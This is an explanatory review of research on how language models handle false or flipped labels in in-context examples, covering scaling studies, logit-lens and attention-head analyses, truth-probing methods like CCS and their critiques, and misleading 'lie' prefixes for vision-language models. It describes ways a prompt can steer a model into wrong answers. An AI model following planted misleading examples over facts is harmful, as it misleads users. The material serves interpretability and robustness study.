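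The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped. By the calculation used for UnifiedQA, it reversed about 84% of its answers. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed, and the GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the ordinary meaning of a label emerges with scale.

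Only the PaLM comparison isolates the effect of size, because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data and procedure. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, and its training differed from GPT-3's. The largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, did not flip its answers, so a very large model does not necessarily do so.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also changed the result. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell below chance, even with every label flipped. They hadn't become worse at learning from examples in general. When Wei and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the untuned one by 9.6 points. Tuning seems to have improved the models' ability to learn new labels, but increased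 their reliance on the usual meanings of familiar labels even more. It doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which readily followed flipped labels, belongs to OpenAI's instruction-following InstructGPT family.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical explanation for the role of size. It represents a model's size by the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes, which is roughly the number of independent features those matrices can use. In this analysis, larger models are more easily distracted by noise in the prompt than smaller ones. The paper's experiments with LLaMA models agreed.

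### Small models and the override rate

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task:

override rate = P(prediction = true label **and** prediction = swapped label)

This rate is zero by construction, whether a model ignores the demonstrations or follows them perfectly. The permutation moves every label, so no prediction can match both the true label and the swapped label.

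The paper also describes the rate in words, as the share of predictions that are correct under the inverted mapping. That share is not zero. In a two-class task it is simply 100% minus the accuracy, because Krishna Kumar leaves out replies that match neither label. These are the accuracies on SST-2, a set of film reviews:

| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
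|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.7% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
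| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

After eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped label 62.6% of the time. A confused model that was guessing would score about 50% against the original labels, so scores near 50% are ambiguous, but scores well below that are harder to explain as guessing. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the same Llama model scored 41.1% and Mistral-7B scored 37.0%. Small models can evidently follow flipped labels some of the time, although none did so consistently.

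Model size explains little within this range. Of the three Gemma models, the middle-sized one resisted best. Every model in the table did worse with eight flipped examples than with four, so the decline might have continued if Krishna Kumar had used 32 examples, as Wei and colleagues did.

Tasks with more classes show whether such losses come from copying. On a four-class news task, permuted labels lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 85.6% to 43.9%. The model chose the swapped label 20.8% of the time and the other two wrong labels 35.3% of the time combined (about 18% each). Most of the loss with eight examples therefore looks like confusion rather than copying. GPT-J's preference for the swapped label became clear over 40 examples, though on different datasets.

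### A formula for the number of examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a formula for how the examples gradually outweigh a label's ordinary meaning. If N is the number of permuted demonstrations, the probability that the model follows the permutation is

p = σ(b + γN^(1−α)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term b is the log-odds of following the permutation before any examples, and it is strongly negative because models default to the usual meanings of words. The constant γ scales the effect of the examples, and α discounts later ones, so each example adds less to the log-odds than the one before. In the joke-quiz calculation near the start, by contrast, every wrong answer multiplied the odds by the same factor.

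With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 2% with no examples, 24% with eight, 50% with 16 and 91% with 40. An experimenter who stopped at eight examples would report that the model resists swapped labels, even though it usually follows them at 40. The probability reaches 50% at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 16 here.

The experimenters tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sentences from financial news and rotating the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The predicted and observed probabilities correlated at r = 0.96. The model needed substantially more examples to follow the rotated labels than to adopt the personas in the main experiments.

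The 0.96 correlation is weaker evidence about the number of examples than it may seem, because it covers all combinations of example number and steering strength. Steering means adding a vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards or away from the permuted labels. It adds a term, a × m, inside the formula's brackets, where m is the steering strength. The tests on held-out data used unseen steering strengths, not unseen numbers of examples, so they don't show that results at eight examples would predict what happens at 100. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and the model may switch earlier or later on a single prompt.

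### Error or new rule

When a model follows swapped labels, experimenters can score its answer as either wrong or correct. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) scored answers both ways in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. They tested seven models of about a billion parameters each, including transformers, state-space models (which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every token) and hybrids of the two.

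One experiment used Min and colleagues' design, with answers scored against the true labels. On tasks such as sentiment analysis, accuracy varied significantly with the share of correct demonstrations, which contradicts Min and colleagues' main finding. When none or a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made the models less accurate. Another experiment used swapped labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key. Every model then scored higher with the demonstrations than without them, because following the swapped labels was now counted as learning rather than as an error.

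These gains do not prove that the models had learned the new rule. A model that gets 70% right in a two-class task would get 30% under a reversed answer key. If the demonstrations confused it into guessing at random, its score under that key would rise to 50%. Only a score well above chance under the reversed key would show that it had learned the new rule.

Other researchers also treat swapped labels as something the model should learn. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses a task in which the model must answer "No" if a series of steps leads back to the starting point and "Yes" otherwise. Demonstrations alone worked very poorly, while fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked significantly better. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually do significantly worse with flipped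 labels than with ordinary ones. In these experiments, the model fails if it keeps the labels' usual meaning. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) treats demonstrations with images similarly.

Neither way of marking is right in general. Labels are conventions, and people use them in unexpected ways. For example, a "positive" medical test is often bad news. If 40 examples consistently use "positive" for bad news and the prompt has no conflicting instruction, continuing the pattern is reasonable. If the prompt includes an instruction to give the sentiment of a review, as Krishna Kumar's prompts did, the instruction and the examples conflict, and it is unclear which the user wants the model to follow. A factual question leaves less room for doubt. "Capital" has a settled meaning, so wrong answers in the examples don't make Mombasa the capital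 of Kenya.

Random labels contain no rule to learn, so any loss of accuracy after them is harm. Permuted labels do contain a rule, and some of GPT-J's 28-point gap with them may come from learning it correctly. Its 15-point gap with random labels is therefore a better measure of harm. Permuted labels are a good test of whether a model follows its prompt, but not of whether falsehoods mislead it.

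### One repeated label

An uneven mix of labels can also mislead a model, whether or not the labels are correct. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters, without instruction tuning) eight demonstrations all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced mix of labels. In a version with four animals, accuracy was zero after eight identical labels but 45% to 73% after random ones.

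The last example had a disproportionate influence. Placing one "dog" example immediately before the question raised accuracy from zero to 100%, but placing the same example first had no effect. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

These results point to a risk in using short prefixes with random labels. If an experimenter draws eight labels at random from two classes, at least seven will be the same about 7% of the time, and the model may then follow the majority whatever the examples contain. Halawi and colleagues avoided a systematic bias toward one class by drawing each class with equal probability.

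Liu also tried five nonsense words as labels. Together, these words received 42% to 67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. The result supports Long and colleagues' view that demonstrations determine which answers are available. Liu considers the result incompatible with the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, because no coherent concept links the nonsense words. This conclusion seems too strong, since a model could have learned the more general concept that answers come from whatever list the examples use.

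### Current models and step-by-step reasoning

In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested commercial classification models, which read a text and estimate how likely each option on a supplied list is to be right. The main one was TypeSafe's Jev. The prompts contained labelled examples similar to the text to be classified, chosen by searching a larger pool. On easy items with three correctly labelled examples, Jev was right about 92% of the time. Mislabelling one, two or all three examples lowered its accuracy by 2.9, 11.4 and 38.2 percentage points, respectively.

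A wrong label removes correct evidence and also adds false evidence. The usual comparison with correct demonstrations combines these effects, but a further condition with the examples deleted can separate them. If D is accuracy after the deletion, and C and F are accuracy after correct and false demonstrations as before, then

C − F = (C − D) + (D − F)

The first bracket is the loss from removing the correct examples, and the second is the loss from adding the false ones. Bodner found that changing the labels of one, two or three examples to different wrong ones lowered the score by an average of 13.1 points more than deleting the examples did. With all three changed, the difference was 27.6 points. Giving the examples the same wrong label, instead of different ones, lowered the score by a further 13.2 points on average, which fits Liu's result with repeated labels.

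Wrong labels also harmed models other than Jev. When Bodner gave 30% of the pool a wrong label from a similar class, Jev lost 7.0 points and six other decision models lost an average of 12.6. Four of those six did worse than with no examples at all, whereas GPT-J in Min and colleagues' experiment still did better than with no examples when every label was wrong. This is probably because Bodner chose examples for their similarity to the question, which makes copying easier. Similarly, when Long and colleagues took all the examples from the wrong classes, the ones most similar to the question did more damage than randomly chosen ones.

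Bodner also tested a general chat model, OpenAI's GPT-6-luna, on one dataset. Wrong labels in the pool hurt it too, and concentrated errors were again worse. But Bodner read the model's answers from its probabilities for the option letters, so the test doesn't show how it would have answered after reasoning at length.

The evidence on step-by-step reasoning comes from smaller models. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters followed flipped labels on tasks with a fixed set of answers when it wrote out its reasoning. Performance stayed fairly stable with a few demonstrations that contained faulty reasoning, but with 40, accuracy halved on questions about dates and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

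## How a text model processes false examples

A model given false examples may compute the right answer and then override it, or it may never compute the right answer at all. To find out which, researchers read out the model's prediction partway through the computation and remove parts of the model to see whether the error goes away.

### From the prompt to a prediction

GPT-J, the model with the most detailed results, is a stack of 28 layers. For every token in the prompt it keeps a vector, which starts out as the token's embedding. Each layer adds two things to that vector:

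vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it, an early layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes one position at a time. Only the attention heads move information between positions. At the last token, where the model answers, each head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies the tokens' vectors by its own matrix, averages them using the weights, and adds the result to the stream. A wrong label in an example can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads move information from that label to later positions.

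After the last layer, L, the model turns the final vector h_L into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row per token. The scores, or logits, become probabilities once the model exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the vector from an earlier layer:

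logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

This gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. Halawi and colleagues prefer it to a trained probe because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, whereas the lens reads the stream the same way as the model's own output step. But a middle layer may hold the answer in a form that only later layers convert into the output format, so a poor lens reading doesn't prove that the answer is absent.

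### Where the predictions diverge

Halawi and colleagues applied the lens to 11 models, using the classification tasks and permuted labels described earlier. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples had correct or permuted labels. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with permuted ones. They call this point the critical layer, defined as the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. The critical layer was layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

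After false examples, reading out GPT-J's answer at layer 16 gave higher accuracy than running the full model on all but one dataset. For Llama-2-7B, reading out at layer 19 was more accurate than running the full model on all 14 datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking" because the extra computation makes the answer worse. The term doesn't refer to reasoning that a model writes out. They found the same pattern in models of different sizes, in instruction-tuned versions, and after random or half-correct labels.

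For some questions, GPT-J seems to have the right answer at layer 16 and lose it in later layers. Averaged over the 14 datasets, however, reading out at layer 16 raised accuracy after false examples only from 37.4% to 47.7%, while the same reading after correct examples gave 64.0%. More than half of the 28-point gap was therefore already present at layer 16, either because the false examples had disturbed the processing by then or because the lens could not decode the answer.

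Some of the accuracy lost in the late layers has little to do with false examples, since stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct. The pattern also depends on the prompt's wording. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for the SST-2 film reviews. With ten of them, accuracy after false labels rose through the layers and then fell. With four it did not, and with one accuracy was poor regardless of the labels.

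### Removing late layers and heads

The lens shows when the wrong answer overtakes the correct one but not which components cause it. Halawi and colleagues therefore set the outputs of the attention heads, the MLPs or both to zero in late layers (those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX) and ran the rest of the model as usual. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets, and the gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

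| Model | Removed | Permuted labels | Correct labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% | 28.1 |
| GPT-J | late heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 16.9 |
| GPT-J | late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% | 27.9 |
| GPT-J | both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT2-XL | nothing | 42.0% | 54.2% | 12.2 |
| GPT2-XL | late heads | 46.1% | 54.1% | 8.0 |
| GPT2-XL | late MLPs | 42.9% | 52.5% | 9.6 |
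| GPT2-XL | both | 44.6% | 53.7% | 9.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | nothing | 45.2% | 61.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | late heads | 44.4% | 60.9% | 16.4 |
| GPT-NeoX | late MLPs | 44.8% | 56.8% | 12.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | both | 46.1% | 62.2% | 16.1 |

In GPT-J, almost all the benefit of stopping early comes from skipping the late attention heads. Removing them raised accuracy after false labels by 10 points and lowered accuracy after correct labels by about one point, while removing the MLPs barely changed accuracy. This makes sense if the late heads carry over the false labels from the examples, since MLPs have no direct access to the examples.

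The result is much weaker in the other two models. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT2-XL's gain of 4 points is only about twice the standard error of the difference. Removing GPT-NeoX's late heads did not improve its accuracy. The gap alone can also mislead. Removing GPT-NeoX's late MLPs narrowed the gap by more than 4 points, but only because its accuracy after correct examples fell.

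### Heads that copy labels

Late attention heads do many things. To find the ones that copy false labels, Halawi and colleagues adapted the idea of the induction head. Instead of earlier occurrences of the same token, the head they were looking for would find earlier examples of the same class as the question and copy their labels. They scored every head h by where it looks when the model is about to answer:

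PM(h) = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

PM stands for prefix matching. They computed it on a toy task of sorting objects into vegetables, sports and animals. Suppose the examples run "tomato: sport, garlic: sport, hockey: animal, tennis: animal, horse: vegetable, cow: vegetable", and the question is "beet". Here are the scores of three invented heads:

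| Head | Attention to labels of tomato and garlic | Attention to labels of hockey and tennis | Attention to labels of horse and cow | PM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the same class | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20/2 = 0.50 |
| Looks at all labels equally | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.60/2 = 0 |
| Ignores labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first head puts most of its attention on two copies of the word "sport". If it also raises the probability of the word it attends to, it makes the model more likely to call a beet a sport. Halawi and colleagues call such a head a false induction head. In all three models in the table of removals, the scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

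They then removed the five heads with the highest scores in GPT-J, about 1% of all its heads. The gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, roughly as much as when they removed every late head (28.1 to 16.9 points, or 40%). Accuracy after correct examples fell by about 1.3 points. They chose the heads using only the toy task, so the effect on real datasets is not a result of choosing heads that happened to work there.

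The benefit depends on which heads are removed. Removing five random heads as a control barely raised accuracy after permuted labels. After random labels, removing the chosen heads shrank the gap by 31%, while removing the random ones widened it by 19%. After half-correct labels, the gap shrank by 15% without the chosen heads and grew by 17% without the random ones.

The results behind these averages are noisy, since a percentage change means little when the initial gap is small. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, removing the chosen heads closed 116% of the gap after random labels, and removing random heads closed 47%. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy after correct examples by 6 points.

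A head might attend to the false labels without promoting them, so Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output on the toy task. On average, the five heads gave the permuted label a logit 6.5 higher than the correct one. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads therefore clearly promote the permuted label, but the 6.5 figure doesn't measure how far a head moves the final answer. The method rescales each head's output before converting it to logits, which can make a small contribution look large.

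### The test with letters as labels

Halawi and colleagues tested whether GPT-J had simply learned from the examples that "positive" now means "negative", in which case it would not be copying anything false. They reasoned that the words themselves would then not matter, so the lens should show the same thing with arbitrary labels. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B". Accuracy after incorrect examples still fell in the late layers, but the earlier layers no longer did better than chance, as they had with the original words. They concluded that the truth of the labels matters to the result.

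That conclusion goes a little too far. Nothing outside the prompt makes "A" mean "positive", so with letters as labels, the "incorrect" examples aren't false in any useful sense, and a model has no basis for an answer until it has read the examples. Real words already have meanings, which the middle layers evidently use. The test therefore shows that the ordinary meaning of the label words produces the good answers in the middle layers, but it doesn't show whether the late layers respond to falsehood or simply apply whatever labeling the examples use.

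### The same heads with true and false labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, come closer to an answer. They worked out how three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) label sentences by example, mostly with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, it works roughly like this:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers look back from each label to the sentence before it and write that sentence's class into the label's vector.
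2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with those stored classes. They copy the labels that match.
3. About two dozen other heads push against whichever label came last, which keeps the model from just repeating it.

They tested the first two steps by changing one example at a time and measuring the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. Class seems to be the only information about a sentence that reaches the answer through its label's vector.

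Like false induction heads, the heads in the second step find examples of the same class and copy their labels. This process doesn't depend on whether the labels are true, so if GPT-J works the same way, "false" describes the examples rather than the heads. Removing these heads would do little harm with familiar labels because the model can use the meanings of the words instead, as the small loss in GPT-J suggests. It can't do this with "foo" and "bar". When Gao and Gao removed Qwen3-4B's most important copying heads, the margin fell by 0.74 nats, whereas removing random heads raised it by 0.02. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied additions whose results are all one too high, likewise reports that its induction heads help with a cipher and with base-8 addition. It also found two other groups of heads involved in handling false examples.

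To separate copying from word meaning, Gao and Gao gave the models 12 examples labelled with real words, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped the words. They always measured the margin towards the label that the examples imply:

R = (margin with normal labels + margin with swapped labels) / 2

P = (margin with normal labels − margin with swapped labels) / 2

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B, R was about 2.9 nats and P about 2.5. With normal labels they add up to 5.4 nats, and with swapped labels they nearly cancel, leaving about 0.3 nats in favour of the swapped label. The other two models were similar.

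This suggests that the small models that scored close to 50% after eight flipped examples may not have been guessing, since two strong, opposing and nearly equal influences would give the same score. The split is only arithmetic, so it can't show that the two parts come from different components. Removing most of the MLPs gave more direct evidence. It worsened performance by 3.8 nats with the normal words but only 1.1 with meaningless symbols, so using word meaning seems to depend much more on the MLPs than copying does.

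The newer work differs from that of Halawi and colleagues in the number of heads involved. In Qwen3-4B, removing any single head caused a drop of at most 0.14 nats. Twenty copying heads together accounted for about 60% of the effect of changing the examples' classes in that model, all of it in SmolLM3-3B and about half in Llama-3.2-3B. Doubling the output of three strong copying heads helped, but even quadrupling it did not make up for the loss of the other seventeen. Some late heads push against the latest label, and removing them nearly tripled the margin, so a model without any late heads loses some resistance to copying as well as the copying itself. Gao and Gao found the same components in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the copying heads still played the same role after instruction tuning.

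### Right answers midway in newer models

Liu looked for overthinking in Llama-3.2-1B, using the prompts with eight "cat" labels and a dog to classify. Accuracy under the lens was almost 100% at layers 9 to 11 and zero by layer 14. Liu takes this to mean that the model computes "dog" and then overrides it.

The evidence that the middle layers have the answer is weaker than it looks from the accuracy figures. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that preferred "dog" to "cat" whatever the input would also get 100%. After a balanced mix of labels, accuracy fell from almost 100% at the same middle layers to 49% at the last layer. If the middle layers did have the answer, then balanced examples made the model lose it about half the time.

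Liu's interventions on Pythia-1B give more convincing evidence of where the effect arises. Liu ran the same question with balanced labels and copied the attention outputs of three layers into the run with identical labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the 0.44 it had with balanced labels. On average, sets of three layers recovered only 18% of the difference. Copying the outputs of four heads recovered 88%. But zeroing the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" did not restore "dog", and it made the model perform worse with balanced labels. Other heads seem able to perform the same function, as in Qwen3-4B.

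Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain the result with five different nonsense labels, because there is no single label for them to copy. But a head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to, so one that spreads its attention over eight examples can make all five nonsense words more likely at once. Liu's argument therefore rules out only heads that copy one label at a time.

A single wrong example among several right ones can also be detected in the middle layers. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which followed a different operation. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average across this and a made-up vocabulary task. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B used the bad example's operation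 81% of the time, so these errors were mostly not random. Probes found both operations in the early and middle layers, while the logit lens showed confidence in either one only near the final layer. At the last layer shown, one bad example lowered the probability of the right operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from zero to 0.22.

Jiao and colleagues traced the errors to two sets of attention heads. Heads in the first set, mainly in early to middle layers, give certain positions too much attention and change their output a lot when the example there is wrong. Heads in the second set, mainly in late layers, shift their support to the wrong operation. Removing a few heads from either set raised accuracy by up to 11% of its original value in Llama-3.2-3B and 10% in Qwen3-0.6B, but by less than 5% in Llama-3.1-8B and less than 2% in Qwen3-4B. Removing random heads made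 all four models worse. The early-layer heads don't fully match the findings for GPT-J, where the errors seemed to start at layer 13. The task may explain the difference, because these models could only guess at the operation without examples, so the late layers had no prior answer to override.

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found part of the effect in MLPs, although MLPs hardly mattered in GPT-J. Each of their prompts contains a false theory in science, mathematics or history, several worked examples that follow it, and then a question about the real world. They searched the last 12 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers for MLP neurons that became more active when the examples were present and that favoured the false theory's answer. Resetting 50 of these neurons to their values without the examples moved the margin towards the true answer by 0.07, a very small shift, while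 resetting matched random neurons had almost no effect. The best candidates were in the last three layers, but the search did not cover the first 24.

The same work shows that newer models still behave this way. Among replies that matched either the true or the false theory's answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one 55% of the time, Moonshot's Kimi K3 45% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. The prompts state the false theory as well as demonstrating it, so part of the effect comes from the statement. In the Qwen3 base models, though, removing the examples raised the share of true answers by 30 points, while removing the statement raised it by only 8. Li and colleagues did not examine the internal processing of the larger commercial models. Evidence about that processing still comes from models of at most about 20 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with one-word answers. Nobody seems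 to have traced it while a model reasons at length before answering.

### A probe for truth

The logit lens shows what a model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. Burns and colleagues designed a probe called contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find what a model represents as true, regardless of what it would output. CCS compares two statements for each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

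The experimenters record the model's hidden state at the end of each statement. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so they subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". They then fit a probe that turns a state φ into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here θ is a direction in the space of hidden states, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement, the fit minimises the average of

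[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Neither is enough alone:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
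| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could output 0.5 for every statement, and without the consistency loss, it could label every statement false. For a new question, the probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two accuracies.

They tested the probe with the block of absurd trivia that had lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy by 9.5 points. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The probe's accuracy rose slightly when it was fitted to the encoder, from 82.1% to 83.8%, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it was fitted to the decoder, nearly as much as the model's own. Like the readings from GPT-J, these results are consistent with the prefix interfering late in the model's processing. But, as with the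 outputs, the cause may have been the unfamiliar text and not the false answers.

In DeBERTa, the prefix affected the probe more than the output, lowering the probe's accuracy by 3.1 points and the model's own accuracy by 0.8. In GPT-J, T5 and RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction, but the prefix had not lowered those models' own accuracy much either.

### Other features that fit the probe

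A direction that separates "Yes" from "No" answers consistently need not have anything to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for the loss above. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

- the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0
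- the confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two is always zero.

So a banana detector scores as well as a perfect truth detector. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that fitting will produce it or that a single direction in the hidden states can represent it.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have registered whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of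 the prompt.

One of their tests used a prompt much like a misleading prefix. It contained worked examples of sorting texts by topic, in which Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company. The examples included the explanation that she always gets those wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The fitted probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. They did well on other topics. Two simpler methods, which look for the largest difference or for clusters among the hidden states, mostly gave the right topic. A probe can therefore follow the pattern of errors in the examples, which Burns and colleagues had hoped it would avoid.

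Burns had answered this kind of worry in a December 2022 essay. He argued that a model may have several truth-like features, but only a few, so one could list them all and pick out the one for the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that to predict internet text, a model must represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of these representations would look as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Their argument is plausible, but they don't count such features, so the number remains a conjecture. They also found that the simpler methods mostly agreed with CCS, which suggests that CCS's results depend mostly on the contrast pairs and little on its special loss.

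One result for UnifiedQA doesn't depend on this dispute. Burns and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the model's hidden states with the correct answers supplied, and it scored 89.8% without the absurd trivia and 90.1% with it. The hidden states still contained the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, although this doesn't show that the model used it.

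## Comparing text-only models with vision-language models

The claim that vision-language models are easier to mislead comes from *Mitigating Lies in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Li and Xie, 2022), a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. Li, Li and Xie extended earlier work on "lies" in language models to visual question answering. They reported that prefixes of lies had "a more obvious misleading effect" on vision-language models than on language models. They also tried adding a visual prefix, which places images in the misleading prefix before the real question, and they found that false text with images that agreed with it did even more harm.

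The conference's records of this work contain only an abstract. It doesn't include the names of the models or datasets, or the wording of the prefix. It also gives no accuracies, so the size of the difference is unknown. The abstract doesn't mention a control prefix with correct answers, which matters because Burns and colleagues saw similar results with true and false trivia. If a vision-language model's training text consists largely of captions and short questions about pictures, any block of trivia might disrupt it more than it disrupts a text-only model.

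Extra images can lower accuracy even without false answers, so the visual prefix needs its own control. *TwinICL* (2026) compares image and text versions of the same tasks. When the experimenters stated the task outright and added example images without answers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on image questions fell, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's rose. To show that agreement between false text and false images causes a drop in accuracy, an experimenter would have to compare that prefix with one containing the same number of images and true answers.

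### The Gaussian mixture defence

Li, Li and Xie also propose a defence that needs no correct answers to learn from. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats a set of vectors as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. With two clusters, the density at a vector φ is

p(φ) = π₁N(φ; μ₁, S₁) + π₂N(φ; μ₂, S₂)

where π is a cluster's share of the data, μ its centre and S its spread. The usual fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It works out how probable it is that each vector belongs to each cluster, then adjusts the clusters to fit the vectors they probably contain. Afterwards, the probability that a vector belongs to the first cluster is π₁N(φ; μ₁, S₁) / p(φ).

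In an invented one-dimensional example, two equally common clusters are centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A point at 0.3 is 11 times as likely under the second cluster as under the first, so the model gives it a 92% probability of belonging to the second.

The abstract doesn't specify which vectors the method clusters. If they are hidden states, the method could serve the same purpose as the probe of Burns and colleagues, with true answers in one cluster and false answers in the other. But the objection of Farquhar and colleagues would also apply, because the clustering will find whatever feature separates the data best. With photographs, that might be whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

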